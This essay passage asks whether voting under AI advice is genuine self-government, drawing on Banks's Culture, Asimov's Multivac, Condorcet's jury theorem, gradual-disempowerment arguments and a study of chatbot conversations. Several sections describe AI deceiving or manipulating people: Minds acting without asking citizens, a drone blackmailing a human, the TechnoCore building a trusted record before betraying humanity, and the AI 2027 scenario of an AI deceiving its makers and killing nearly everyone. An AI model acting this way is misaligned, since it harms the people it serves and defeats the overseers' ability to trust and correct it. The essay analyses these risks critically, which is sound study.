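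A defender of the Culture could say that the conspirators broke its rules, so the novel doesn't refute Culture democracy. That is fair for the conspirators, but the members of the Gang who were not in the plot also handled the most important event in the Culture's history without asking its citizens. They might plead urgency, since Minds can fight a battle in less time than a human takes to read a ballot question. If that is a good excuse, however, it will cover most of the decisions that matter, because a crisis between civilisations run by fast machines will usually move too quickly for a vote.

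Minds cannot always reject advice either. In *Excession*, the ship *Fate Amenable To Change* receives very forceful advice to leave the sphere alone. Damnjanović quotes its reflection that in theory it could disobey, but in practice it has to heed those who know better. She also quotes from *Use of Weapons* (1990), where the agent Diziet Sma mentions her orders. Her companion reminds her that they don't have orders, only "agreed-on courses of action", and Sma corrects herself. In both scenes, everyone knows that the advice or plan will be followed, although nobody has the authority to command it.

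### What Special Circumstances does without asking

Sma works for Special Circumstances, the covert branch of Contact, which is the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations. Contact tries to steer them towards the Culture's values, and Special Circumstances does the work the Culture would rather keep hidden. Sma says it deals in the moral equivalent of black holes, where the normal rules of right and wrong break down.

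The worst case is the Chelgrians, who lived under a strict caste system. Jacobs recounts how Contact watched them in secret, decided that the castes were holding them back, and quietly created a movement for equality. A civil war followed and billions died, after which the Culture admitted what it had done. The soldier who comes to destroy the Hub at Masaq' is there to avenge the Chelgrian war dead, who cannot enter their heaven until an equal number of Culture citizens have died.

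Any citizen had the right to call a ballot on the plan, but none could do so because only the planners knew it existed. The right to put any question to a vote at any time is only as useful as people's knowledge of what is being done in their name, and this operation depended on secrecy. By the time the public could vote on it, the war had happened. The Chelgrians would not have had a vote in any case, because Banks gives everyone affected by a local matter a vote on it, but only inside a habitat.

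Special Circumstances manipulates the Culture's own citizens too. In *The Player of Games* (1988), it wants Jernau Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, to travel to the Empire of Azad, where an immensely complicated game determines people's rank. When he hesitates, a drone supposedly expelled from Special Circumstances tempts him to cheat in a match at home, then blackmails him into going. His victory over the emperor brings down the empire, which is an excellent result by the Culture's standards, but he had to be tricked into achieving it.

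Many citizens despise Special Circumstances, according to one of its agents in a passage that Damnjanović quotes, and any of them could propose to abolish it. It exists in every novel, so either nobody has tried or the proposal always fails. Its survival could be a genuine majority decision. Banks writes that the urge not to feel useless was the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within itself, and that Contact's good works are the Culture's only justification for living so pleasantly. Voters who feel that way might approve of Contact and prefer not to hear the details.

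### Is the democracy real?

Critics who doubt that the Culture is a democracy have usually paid little attention to its ballots. Heath writes that a "benevolent technocracy" of Minds makes all the important decisions, and Jacobs writes that all power remains in the Minds' hands, but neither mentions the referenda.

Heath takes the technocracy as a premise and argues that once machines have solved society's practical problems, cultures compete only by how well they spread. He thinks the Culture spreads best because it offers endless pleasure and sends out Contact to make other societies resemble it. Its citizens think they are just doing the right thing, and in Heath's view this self-deception is part of why it works. If he is right, a free and honest vote in favour of Contact would be little evidence that people had judged the matter for themselves. But the same could be said of voters in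 any society that raises its children to share its values, including those we readily call democratic.

Jacobs avoids this problem by pointing to the Minds, which shape citizens on purpose. He sees the Culture as liberalism taken to its limit, under the care of machines that oversee its language, its entertainment and the glands that let citizens change their mood at will. His best evidence is Marain, the Culture's language, which Minds designed to influence how its speakers think. While Gurgeh is in Azad, speaking the local language all day, a drone notices that his character is changing.

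The design of Marain, the Culture's language, doesn't prove that the votes are a sham. Everybody has to speak some language, and none is neutral. Marain is rather like the default in a pension plan, and it isn't a secret. But it affects the thinking behind every decision, whereas a pension default affects only one. Its designers were also among the parties to every later vote.

Boris the Brave goes further. His post deliberately reads the books against their author's intention, accepting the Culture's claims about itself only where events bear them out. He finds the citizens suspiciously alike. Gurgeh counts as a misfit, though he shares almost all of the Culture's values, and when the Culture needs a sociopath it has to recruit an outsider. Anyone could raise an army of clones who think as they do, yet nobody has. He concludes that the Minds control what the population is like, probably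 by genetic means. He also thinks they have locked in the values of the Minds who founded the Culture, and that humans are closer to pets than to independent agents.

Much of this depends on what the novels leave out, since they follow only a handful of the Culture's thirty trillion people, mostly abroad. Banks mentions murderers and megalomaniacs in the Culture, and says many of the megalomaniacs are kept busy with elaborate games. He explains the steady population by a convention that each person gives birth to one child, though it would be remarkable if thirty trillion people kept to it without any pressure. Boris the Brave was also working partly from memory. When a reader could not trace one of the ships he named, he deleted the line and explained that an AI he used to refresh his memory of the plot had invented the ship.

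The commenter who remembered the cable cars replies that the Culture has common values but much variety within them. Some fixed values may also be unavoidable, since a society in which anybody can make an army has to be sure that almost nobody wants one. If the Minds have bred out the wish to torment other people, few of us would want it back. These are good replies to the charge that the Culture is a bad place to live, but they are less help on whether its people govern themselves, because they defend choices that are still left to the Minds.

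Banks sided with the Culture. In an email interview conducted in 2010, Roberts (2014) asked him how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view. "Probably too much," he answered, adding "La Culture: c'est moi". He spoke of Minds running "the really complicated stuff" and hoped that people might one day invent AIs smarter and more decent than themselves. He also said that unthinking technology in the Culture is absolutely at people's command, and he counted the Minds among those people.

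This is the best answer to Heath and Jacobs. For Banks, the Minds are citizens, not a power set over the citizens as Heath and Jacobs treat them, and nobody should expect to command a Mind any more than a neighbour. On that view, a Culture whose Minds get their way still governs itself, through its ablest members. But that makes it an epistocracy in practice, whatever its rules about votes. For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed the new AIs, just as Plato's guardians picked their own successors.

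Banks supplied a stricter test than any of his critics. In the same 1994 essay, he defended planned economies but said that real ones had always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of the mass of citizens in choosing the goals and designing the plans. He believed that the Culture had gone beyond planning. This is plausible for houses and holidays, since people don't need to decide together who gets what if they can all have what they want. But abundance doesn't settle whether to interfere with the Chelgrians or what the next generation of Minds should be like. The novels offer little evidence that human citizens' participation is decisive on such questions.

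### Do the Minds check one another?

Unlike Asimov's four Machines, which trusted one another's results, Minds have different characters, keep secrets and disagree. In *Excession*, other Minds grow suspicious of the plot and piece it together. The novel also has a ship Mind, the *Grey Area*, that reads people's thoughts without permission, which is one of the Culture's strongest taboos. The taboo protects humans, but other Minds enforce it only by shunning the ship and calling it Meatfucker, and the *Grey Area* carries on.

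Elected politicians also watch their rivals closely, and this often helps the public because politicians need its votes. A politician who discovers that a minister has lied will tell the voters, since they can throw the minister out. Two Minds who disagree about the Affront have no such reason to involve the humans, because warships, information and the good opinion of other Minds are what count in their dispute. A human with a grievance is therefore safe only if some Mind takes it up. Kind Minds may do so often, and a human with thousands of Minds to turn to has a much better chance than one with a single Machine.

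The arrangement fails on anything that all the Minds agree about, and they are unlikely to disagree about whether Minds should go on designing Minds. Heath notes that Special Circumstances works to keep "carbon fascists", its name for people who think that only human experience matters in itself, from taking power anywhere. He also quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* who suspects the Culture of believing that machines should run every civilisation, and remarks that fewer people want that. An ordinary citizen with doubts about this would have trouble finding a Mind to argue the case.

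Unlike Asimov's steel director, a citizen who distrusts her Hub can get a second opinion by asking a passing ship. But the ship may have learnt from the same sources. Banks told Roberts that the Chelgrian disaster was the Culture's mistake, and that the lesson goes into its statistics and makes later interventions more cautious. If the Minds share those statistics, they will tend to share the errors in them, so agreement among a hundred Minds would be little better evidence than one Mind's opinion.

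Jacobs wonders why the Minds did not see the Chelgrian war coming. Unless Banks was being careless, he thinks the Minds can probably predict and handle people who speak the Culture's language and use its drugs, but are much less good with anyone else. This is only an inference, though it fits Gurgeh, whom they managed perfectly. If he is right, the Minds predict their own voters best, and could often know the result of a ballot before anyone called it.

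### Admirers in the technology industry

Some people who run AI companies admire the Culture. Elon Musk called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" on Twitter, and Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club. Damnjanović finds this baffling, given how far to the left Banks was. Banks called the Culture "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and said its enemy was greed.

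Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, retold the story of Gurgeh's victory in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and argued that the Culture's values are a winning strategy, but he did not mention the blackmail.

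## How to tell whether a vote decides anything

An *ornamental vote* is one that people hold and count but whose result does not depend on their own judgement. The Culture's ballots might be ornamental, and a reader could not tell from their results. Whether they are depends on what would have happened if the people, or the advice, had been different.

Suppose the river town's council voted for the system's recommendation, a basin on the farmland upstream. The *voter test* keeps the recommendation the same and changes the councillors' views. If most of them had walked the fields, talked to the farmers, and decided that the town shouldn't drown good land to protect its shops, would the council still have voted for the basin? The *advice test* keeps the councillors the same and changes the recommendation. If the system had ranked flood walls first, would the same people have voted for walls?

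| Does the result change with the voters' judgement? | Does it change with the advice? | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The voters weigh the advice and decide |
| Yes | No | The voters decide, and the adviser makes no difference |
| No | Yes | The adviser decides, and the vote is ornamental |
| No | No | Something else decides |

If the result follows the AI's advice no matter what the voters think, the town is under AI rule. If it follows neither the advice nor the voters' views, something else may have decided it, such as a budget that covers only one plan or a contract an official has already signed.

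How much a vote decides is a matter of degree. One person changing their mind rarely alters the result in any democracy, so the useful question is how many people would have to change theirs. The simple voter test also fails when the adviser compensates for disobedience, as Asimov's Machines do. The test must then include the adviser's response to people's changed judgement.

### Leaders who ignored the machine

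The example in the last row of the table is a joke by Asimov. Multivac is a giant government computer that appears in more than a dozen of his stories, published between 1955 and 1983. He based the name on UNIVAC, an early American computer, which he wrongly assumed meant "one vacuum tube". Multivac's size and duties vary between stories. In *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), it fills Washington and directs the Earth's economy.

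In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), Earth has just defeated the Denebians, and people credit Multivac with planning the victory. Three of the men who ran the war then confess to one another. John Henderson, the chief programmer, knew that the incoming data were unreliable, so he altered them by intuition. Max Jablonsky knew that Multivac was not working properly, so he altered its results by intuition too. Lamar Swift, who made the final decisions, had guessed that his reports were a "manmade interpretation of manmade data" (quoted in Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War*, 2021), and he tossed a coin whenever he had a hard decision to make.

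Swift would still have tossed the coin if Multivac had recommended the opposite, or if Henderson and Jablonsky, who secretly corrected it, had judged differently. On the hard decisions, neither the computer nor the two men affected the outcome. Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023) finds a serious theme of personal accountability in this light story. If Earth had lost, people would presumably have blamed the computer for decisions made by coin toss. Each of the three men knew only his own part in running the war until they all confessed, and an outsider with the complete official record would have been wrong about how it was run.

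### Would they reject bad advice?

The advice test is too crude when people have a good adviser. It works better if we replace the actual recommendation with a bad one and consider whether people would reject it. A pharmacist may fill every prescription a careful doctor sends her for twenty years and still be a check on him, because she would ring the surgery if he prescribed ten times the safe dose. Likewise, a council that has approved sensible plans for forty years may still be in charge if it would have rejected a foolish one.

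How much control a vote gives the council depends on which bad advice its members can recognise. A pharmacist will notice a tenfold overdose, but probably not a drug that is slightly worse than the alternative. Similarly, the council would refuse a recommendation to flood the school, but would probably approve a site for the basin that will silt up in thirty years. Such a council can veto the disasters it can see, but the system decides everything else, so the vote has some effect but falls well short of self-government.

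Asking councillors whether they would reject bad advice would not settle the question, since most people believe they would. Airports test whether baggage screeners are paying attention by sending fake bombs through the scanner. A town could test its council by presenting a bad plan as the adviser's and seeing whether the council rejects it, provided someone other than the adviser wrote the plan.

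### One voter for the whole country

In "Franchise", Multivac questions Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, its Voter of the Year for the 2008 presidential election. The law obliges him to accept, and he worries that people will blame him for the result. Multivac asks him about all sorts of things but doesn't ask him to choose a candidate. According to TV Tropes, one voter had to talk at length about the price of eggs. The machine combines the answers with its other data. Muller ends up proud that through him the citizens have "exercised once again their free, untrammeled franchise".

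This election seems to pass the voter test. If the whole country had turned against the government, Multivac's data would have been different, and so perhaps would the president. But Multivac uses the citizens' opinions only as evidence, much as a doctor uses a patient's temperature to choose a treatment. Muller says how he feels about eggs, and Multivac works out the winner from this. No citizen compares the candidates and chooses one, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about who should be president.

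Multivac's election has no count that could show whether the machine's forecast was right. Asimov probably had in mind UNIVAC's correct prediction of the 1952 presidential election, but in 1952 people could compare the forecast with the count. If Multivac made a mistake, the wrong candidate would take office and the public would go on believing that it had chosen him. Multivac's defenders could say that a perfect forecast would put the same person in office as an election would, without the expense, but citizens would have no way to recognize bad advice and reject it.

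### The ballot and the building site

A vote can pass both tests and still settle very little if the adviser controls the agenda. Suppose the council has three groups of equal size. One ranks the walls first, the basin second and moving the streets third. Another ranks the basin first, moving the streets second and the walls third. The last ranks moving the streets first, the walls second and the basin third. In head-to-head votes, the walls beat the basin, the basin beats moving the streets, and moving the streets beats the walls, each by two groups to one. The eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet knew of such cycles.

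Now suppose the council votes on two plans, then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with the walls and the basin, the walls win and then lose to moving the streets. If it starts with the basin and the streets, the walls win in the end, and if it starts with the streets and the walls, the basin does. The plan that comes last always wins. Every councillor votes honestly, and a change in their views could change the result, yet whoever sets the order can choose the winner. A system that could predict the councillors' preferences could work out which order to propose. It could also leave a plan off the list. A further test is therefore to keep the voters and the advice the same, change who draws up the ballot, and see whether the result changes.

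Whoever carries out a decision can keep the vote from having any effect. Suppose the council chooses the walls and leaves the work to the system. The system could put the walls at the bottom of its schedule, or build them so low that the town needs the basin anyway. Susan Calvin expected something like this to happen to Byerley's ban on the Society for Humanity. To detect such interference, somebody has to compare what the voters chose with what was built, using information that doesn't come from the builder.

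### Condorcet's jury theorem

These tests show whether people's judgement counts, but not why anyone should want it to. One answer is that many people judging separately are more often right than any of them alone. Condorcet proved a theorem to this effect in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the voters' chances of being right are independent of one another. With an odd number N of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

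P = Σ C(N, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(N − h), adding up the terms from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N

Here h is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of N. Three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 64.8 per cent of the time. For 101 such voters the figure is about 97.9 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as more voters are added. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

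Suppose the 101 voters now have an adviser who is right 95 per cent of the time. A voter who follows the adviser goes from being right 60 per cent of the time to 95. But if all of them follow it, the majority is right exactly when the adviser is, so the electorate goes from about one mistake in fifty decisions to one in twenty. No voter can fix this alone, because if one of them goes back to thinking for herself, she will be wrong more often and the other hundred will still decide the vote.

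The damage doesn't need everybody. Suppose some of the 101 always follow the adviser and the rest judge independently.

| Followers among 101 voters | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% |
| 7 | 99.1% |
| 15 | 98.0% |
| 21 | 96.4% |
| 31 | 95.1% |
| 51 or more | 95.0% |

A few followers make the vote more accurate, because they bring in good information and the other voters can still outvote the adviser when it is wrong. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) shows that the most accurate weight for each opinion is proportional to the logarithm of its odds of being right. The adviser's odds are 19 to 1 and a voter's are 3 to 2, so the adviser's opinion should count about 7.3 times as much as a voter's. With fifteen followers the gain in accuracy has almost gone, and with fifty-one the adviser has a majority.

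In very large electorates, the tipping point comes earlier. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works with a standard model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If voters judging alone choose the right answer more often than the wrong one by a margin m, a large electorate keeps its near-certainty only while the probability of copying stays below

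m / (1 + m)

For voters who are right 60 per cent of the time, m is 0.2 and the limit is one sixth. When the leader is wrong, a sixth of the voters copy it, and 60 per cent of the remaining five sixths comes to exactly half the electorate. With any more copying, the electorate is wrong whenever the leader is. Karge calculates that if the leader is no better than the voters, a limit of one sixth means a correlation of only 1/36, or less than 0.03, between any two people's votes, which few observers would notice. Yet Grofman and colleagues give an example in which each voter has a one-in-five chance of copying a leader who is right 60 per cent of the time, and a huge electorate is then right only 60 per cent of the time as well.

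A worse adviser may therefore do less harm. Voters who are right 60 per cent of the time have no reason to follow an adviser that is right 55 per cent of the time, and if they ignore it, their majority is still right 97.9 per cent of the time. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023), an article in the journal *Analysis*, similarly concludes that Condorcet's result can fail because the leader is reliable.

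However, deference does not always destroy independence. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund (1994) constructs a case with two voters and a leader who is right 80 per cent of the time. Each voter agrees with the leader on 60 per cent of questions and is right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in a similar case without deference. Yet whether one voter is right does not affect the probability that the other is. He concludes that deference can make a group more accurate without violating the theorem's independence assumption.

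This works for two voters but not for a large electorate. In Estlund's example, each voter is right five times in eight when the leader is right and only half the time when the leader is wrong. But a million independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time would split about 60 to 40 in favour of the right answer practically every time, so their accuracy could not drop to a half when the leader is wrong. Voters in a large electorate can therefore be independent only if the leader's mistakes don't make them less accurate.

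### Several advisers

A panel of AI advisers may not solve this problem, because its members may share their errors, as the Culture's Minds may. Five independent advisers that are each right 90 per cent of the time will all be wrong together once in 100,000 decisions. If they learned from the same sources and make all the same mistakes, that rises to once in ten. Either way, the voters see five advisers agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a panel advising one user. When the advisers make similar errors, unanimous wrong answers can become more common than they would be if the errors were independent, and the user cannot tell them from unanimous right ones.

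Under their model, independent advisers should disagree often, even if they are good. If twenty advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 per cent of cases. A panel that hardly ever splits is therefore suspect, though Sasahara and colleagues point out that easy questions also produce agreement. Likewise, 101 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time would usually split somewhere near 61 to 40. If the town keeps voting 98 to 3 on hard questions, it probably isn't getting 101 separate judgements.

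### An adviser who is almost never wrong

Finally, suppose the adviser is right 99.9 per cent of the time. In a thousand decisions, the 101 independent voters will make about 21 mistakes, and a town that simply does what the adviser recommends will make one, so the accuracy argument for independent voting fails. The best mixture of followers and independent voters, with seventeen followers, would make about 0.6 mistakes per thousand decisions, but such a small improvement over the adviser alone is only a weak reason to hold elections.

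A larger electorate would rescue the argument if voters were independent, since about 240 of them would match this adviser and a million would be practically infallible. But real voters are never that independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who never influence one another still share evidence, language and ways of thinking, so they tend to make the same mistakes. A huge electorate is right only about as often as its shared evidence points the right way. If the evidence misleads people in one decision out of fifty, a million voters will also be wrong in about one in fifty. And where everyone looks things up in the adviser's own library, as on an Orbital, a citizen can make up her own mind and still repeat the adviser's errors.

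The figure of 99.9 per cent also needs a source, because somebody must have compared the adviser's answers with the correct ones. Flood forecasts can be checked against what the river did, but no measurement will ever show whether the town was right to flood farmland to save its shops. *The epistemic circumstances of democracy* argues that where no independent authority knows the correct decision, there is a prima facie case, based on knowledge alone, for deciding democratically. Where the adviser's record can be checked and is that good, a case for voting has to rest on something other than accuracy, such as who has the right to decide.

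## How following advice becomes depending on it

The river town's council can reject the system's plan for a basin this year. In thirty years it may still have that right but be unable to use it, because the engineers who could have drawn up another plan will have retired and the town will run on the assumption that the system's plan goes ahead. This can happen without anyone taking power from the council, through a series of decisions that each make sense to the people making them.

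### When checking stops paying

The slide begins with a good record. Each time the system recommends something, the town can pay an independent engineer to review it. On average, a review is worth its price as long as

q · L · e > c

where e is the chance that the recommendation is bad, q is the chance that the review catches a bad one, L is what a bad one costs the town, and c is the price of the review. Suppose a review costs £50,000 and catches half of the bad recommendations, and a bad one costs £8 million.

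Nobody knows e, so the council has to estimate it from the system's record. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if b of the first n recommendations were bad, the chance that the next one is bad is (b + 1)/(n + 2). After ten recommendations, all good, the chance is one in twelve and a review is worth about £333,000. After 78, all good, a review is worth exactly £50,000, and from then on a council that keeps paying for reviews is wasting money by its own estimate.

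Stopping the reviews is sensible, but Laplace's rule assumes that the system stays equally reliable and that somebody notices when it is wrong. The river may change, or the supplier may replace the software. A basin that will silt up in thirty years counts as a success for the first twenty-nine. Once the reviews stop, the council records only obvious failures, so the system looks better than it is and the council sees even less reason to check.

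From the start, individual residents have hardly any reason to check the system's recommendations. If the town has 40,000 people, a bad recommendation costs each of them £200. Before the system has any record, Laplace's rule gives even odds that its first plan is bad. Even a resident who could spot mistakes as well as an engineer would then gain only £50 on average by spending a weekend studying the plan, and only if the council listened to her. After ten good recommendations, she would gain about £8.

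### Rivals who take the advice

Competition may push a town to let its AI adviser make decisions that the town would rather make itself. Suppose the town is competing with another across the river for a factory worth 10 to whichever town gets it. Each town can debate its offer for months or let its adviser settle the terms in an afternoon. If both choose the same method, each has an even chance of getting the factory. If only one uses its adviser, that town gets it. Each town also places some value, v, on working out the terms itself.

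| | The other town debates | The other town uses its adviser |
|---|---|---|
| This town debates | 5 + v | v |
| This town uses its adviser | 10 | 5 |

If v is less than 5, each town does better by using its adviser, whatever the other town does. Both therefore use their advisers and get 5 each, although each would get 5 + v if both debated. An agreement to debate would help them both, but each would gain by breaking it, and a third town further down the river may not want to sign. A town will debate alone only if it thinks making its own decisions is worth more than half a factory.

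*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts similar pressure almost everywhere. It argues that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to those that don't, and that states will face the same choice in defence, diplomacy and economic planning. On this account, competition shifts decisions to AI even if no AI seeks power.

The table leaves out what the advisers might add. If good advice makes both towns richer by more than v, they are better off than before by their own standards, even if they would also have liked to keep the debates. Writers of utopian fiction usually assume that the gain is enormous. So competition can explain why people hand over decisions they would rather keep, but they don't necessarily lose overall. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in what they call relative disempowerment, where people become wealthier in absolute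 terms while their share of economic influence shrinks, and the growth hides the shift.

### Losing the ability to judge

People who stop making a kind of decision gradually lose the skill, and new people don't acquire it. A student who expects AI to do a town's planning will train for something else, and the town has no reason to pay for her training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and note that it can begin before AI can do the work, as soon as people expect that it will.

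*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot use, counts a lost skill as a loss of power only if people needed it to see the world accurately, to work out what they care about, or to act on it. It gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, which it does not count as a loss of power. The ability to recognise bad advice clearly meets this standard.

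The skill of the town's remaining engineers also matters after a mistake. Suppose the system's hundredth recommendation turns out badly after ninety-nine good ones. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next will be bad roughly doubles, from 1 per cent to 2. If the town still has engineers who can catch half of the bad plans, a review is now worth about £78,000 and the council should start paying for reviews again. If the remaining engineers can catch only one in ten, a review is worth about £16,000 and the council does better to carry on without one. It now has more reason to doubt the system but is still right not to check. It could train new engineers, but that takes years and the plan for the lower bridge is due in the spring.

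### Rebuilding around the adviser

Other institutions then begin to depend on the system too. The town closes its planning office because it costs money and always agrees with the system. The regional government gives towns only a week to submit their flood plans, since every town can now produce one in a day. Insurers stop covering works that the system hasn't approved. Nobody is trying to weaken the council, but if it wants to reject a recommendation, it must now miss the deadline, go without insurance, and find somebody who still knows how to design a flood wall.

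Kulveit and colleagues describe this dependence at the national level. Politicians still officially make the decisions, but they turn to AI systems to learn which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Voters find it harder to criticise the results, and anyone who wants to review a system's reasoning may need another AI system's help.

They also argue that governments have looked after their people partly because people vote, but also because governments needed them to work, pay taxes and fight, and because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If machines take over these roles, people can still vote, but they lose the other sources of pressure on their governments. The main evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income, so it depends less on its citizens' taxes and tends to be less answerable to them.

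This argument rests on incentives and historical comparison, and nobody has measured the effect for AI. Rentier states are also an imperfect guide to countries with old, popular democratic institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people could still check the machines' work, dependence might stop growing before it was complete. The Culture is a partial counterexample, since its Minds need nothing from humans and treat them very well. But its humans rely on the Minds' goodwill, whereas a government that needs its taxpayers has a reason to treat them decently even when it doesn't like them.

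### A result nobody chose

Nearly everyone in this story has acted reasonably. The council stopped paying for reviews that were no longer worth the money, the student picked a career with a future, and the regional government asked for plans at a speed that every town could manage. Yet the town came to depend on the system without anyone proposing that it should or the council voting on it.

The fact that nobody chose this arrangement is not much of a complaint by itself. Nobody chose the English language or the street plan of most old cities either, and people live happily with both. But speakers of a language can go on changing it freely, whereas in the town each step makes the next harder to refuse, so the people who take the early steps leave fewer choices to those who come later. A council in the fifth year could keep two engineers in practice by paying their salaries, but by the fortieth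 year it would have to rebuild the profession.

People might notice the change and stop it, but they are never asked to decide on it as a whole, and at each step there is a good case for going along. Kulveit and colleagues add that the remedies interfere with one another. For example, if machines do most of the work, a state can support its citizens by sharing out the proceeds. The citizens then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on them for tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent the outcome they describe.

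### The Hegemony and the TechnoCore

Dan Simmons's novels *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) depict a society that has come to depend heavily on AI advice. They are set some seven centuries from now in the Hegemony of Man, a union of more than two hundred planets. It has a Senate, a chief executive named Meina Gladstone, and the All Thing, in which citizens debate public questions over a network. The TechnoCore, a civilisation of AIs that peacefully left human control more than three hundred years earlier, advises the government. Its councillor, Albedo, attends Gladstone's war meetings as a projection.

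The advice is very good. According to Shmoop's *The TechnoCore*, a study guide to the first novel, the AIs can predict 98.9995 per cent of human events up to two hundred years ahead. They also built and manage the *farcasters*, portals that people step through to reach other planets and that hold the Hegemony together. Shmoop describes the All Thing as what the internet became and says the AIs control it. On that reading, they advise the voters and also run the forum where the voters argue, as a Hub does in the Culture.

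In the second novel, the TechnoCore attacks the Hegemony's worlds with fleets that everyone believes belong to the Ousters, modified humans who live between the stars and have rejected the Hegemony's way of life. Meanwhile the government is preparing to use a weapon made with TechnoCore technology against the Ousters at the planet Hyperion, and it would kill every human there too. Gladstone finds out in time from two sources outside the usual channels, a diplomat who has gone to talk to the Ousters and an artificial copy of the poet John Keats, who reports what he learns in dreams.

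The TechnoCore's record does not protect against this kind of failure. Laplace's rule treats mistakes as random, but an adviser with its own purposes can choose when to mislead. It can be right a thousand times about harvests and elections, then mislead once about a weapon. Its long record would make people more likely to follow that one bad recommendation.

Gladstone has the farcasters destroyed. The Hegemony falls apart, civilisation collapses on many planets, and rioters kill her. A people may therefore be unable to dismiss an adviser without terrible losses, even when it knows the adviser is an enemy. In Simmons's sequels, *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997), set nearly three centuries later, a revived Catholic Church governs most of the old worlds and secretly works with the TechnoCore. The AIs have supplied a starship drive that kills everyone on board, and the Church's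 crews use it because the Church can resurrect them afterwards. Humanity suffered enormous losses to end one dependence, but has accepted another that continues even after death.

The novels are an imperfect test case because the TechnoCore is a conspirator and not every world joined freely. Even if the AIs had been loyal, though, the Hegemony would have relied on the same portals and predictions and been just as helpless without them. It was already completely dependent before anyone knew of the betrayal. On the ocean planet Maui-Covenant, it was humans who punished refusal: people rebelled against the opening of a farcaster, and the Hegemony's own military crushed them.

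### Scenarios set closer to home

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, moves this story to the near future and gives it two endings. In one, American officials keep a leading company's AI running despite evidence that it is deceiving its makers, because they fear China will catch up. The AI's successor gives such good advice that the officials come to trust it and let it do more and more. It later kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning. Officials still rely heavily on AI advice, and a small committee ends up with a great deal of power.

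In the first ending, as in Simmons's plot, a trusted adviser has been hostile from early on. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of control without a hostile adviser. Both accounts depend on officials trusting the advice because it has been good and fearing that they will fall behind a rival. A scenario can make these events easy to picture, but it can't show how likely people are to behave that way.

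### How people use today's chatbots

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations between the public and the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. To protect privacy, they had AI models read and classify the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the risk in the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

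Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgement or important personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent on society and culture and less than 1 per cent on software development.

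The researchers also found people who had clearly let the assistant decide for them. Some sent romantic messages exactly as the assistant had written them, then came back for the next one. Others asked who was right in a quarrel and accepted the answer. Nearly all the people who handed over moral judgements had asked the assistant for its opinion, and few argued with it. This fits the idea that people slide into dependence by seeking out advice, without the assistant having to push them.

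In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Conversations in which people visibly acted against their own values got far fewer positive ratings, often because the users regretted what they had done, but those in which people came to believe something false got more. People who have been misled don't know there is anything to complain about. The risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why. Users may have changed, or a different set of users may have started leaving ratings.

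The study has several limitations. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Anthropic's models did the rating. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not a fully independent check on that argument. The researchers saw single conversations rather than following people over time, and they usually could not tell whether anyone took the advice. One week of chats would not show any of the steps that make dependence hard to reverse. The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and health, so the users' behaviour is at best a hint about how voters or ministers would treat a political adviser.

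The hint gets even weaker as the adviser gets better. In 2025, some users could tell that a message didn't sound like them, or that a plan had gone wrong, and said so. With a far more capable adviser, fewer people would have cause for regret, and those who did might not be able to tell. Sharma and colleagues also say that deference is not in itself a loss of power. On their definition, people lose power only if deferring leaves them with false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit what they care about. An adviser that told its users the truth, understood their values perfectly and made every decision for them accordingly would therefore take no power from them, though handing over so many decisions would count as a severe risk on the study's rating scale.

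## Can an adviser know your interests better than you do?

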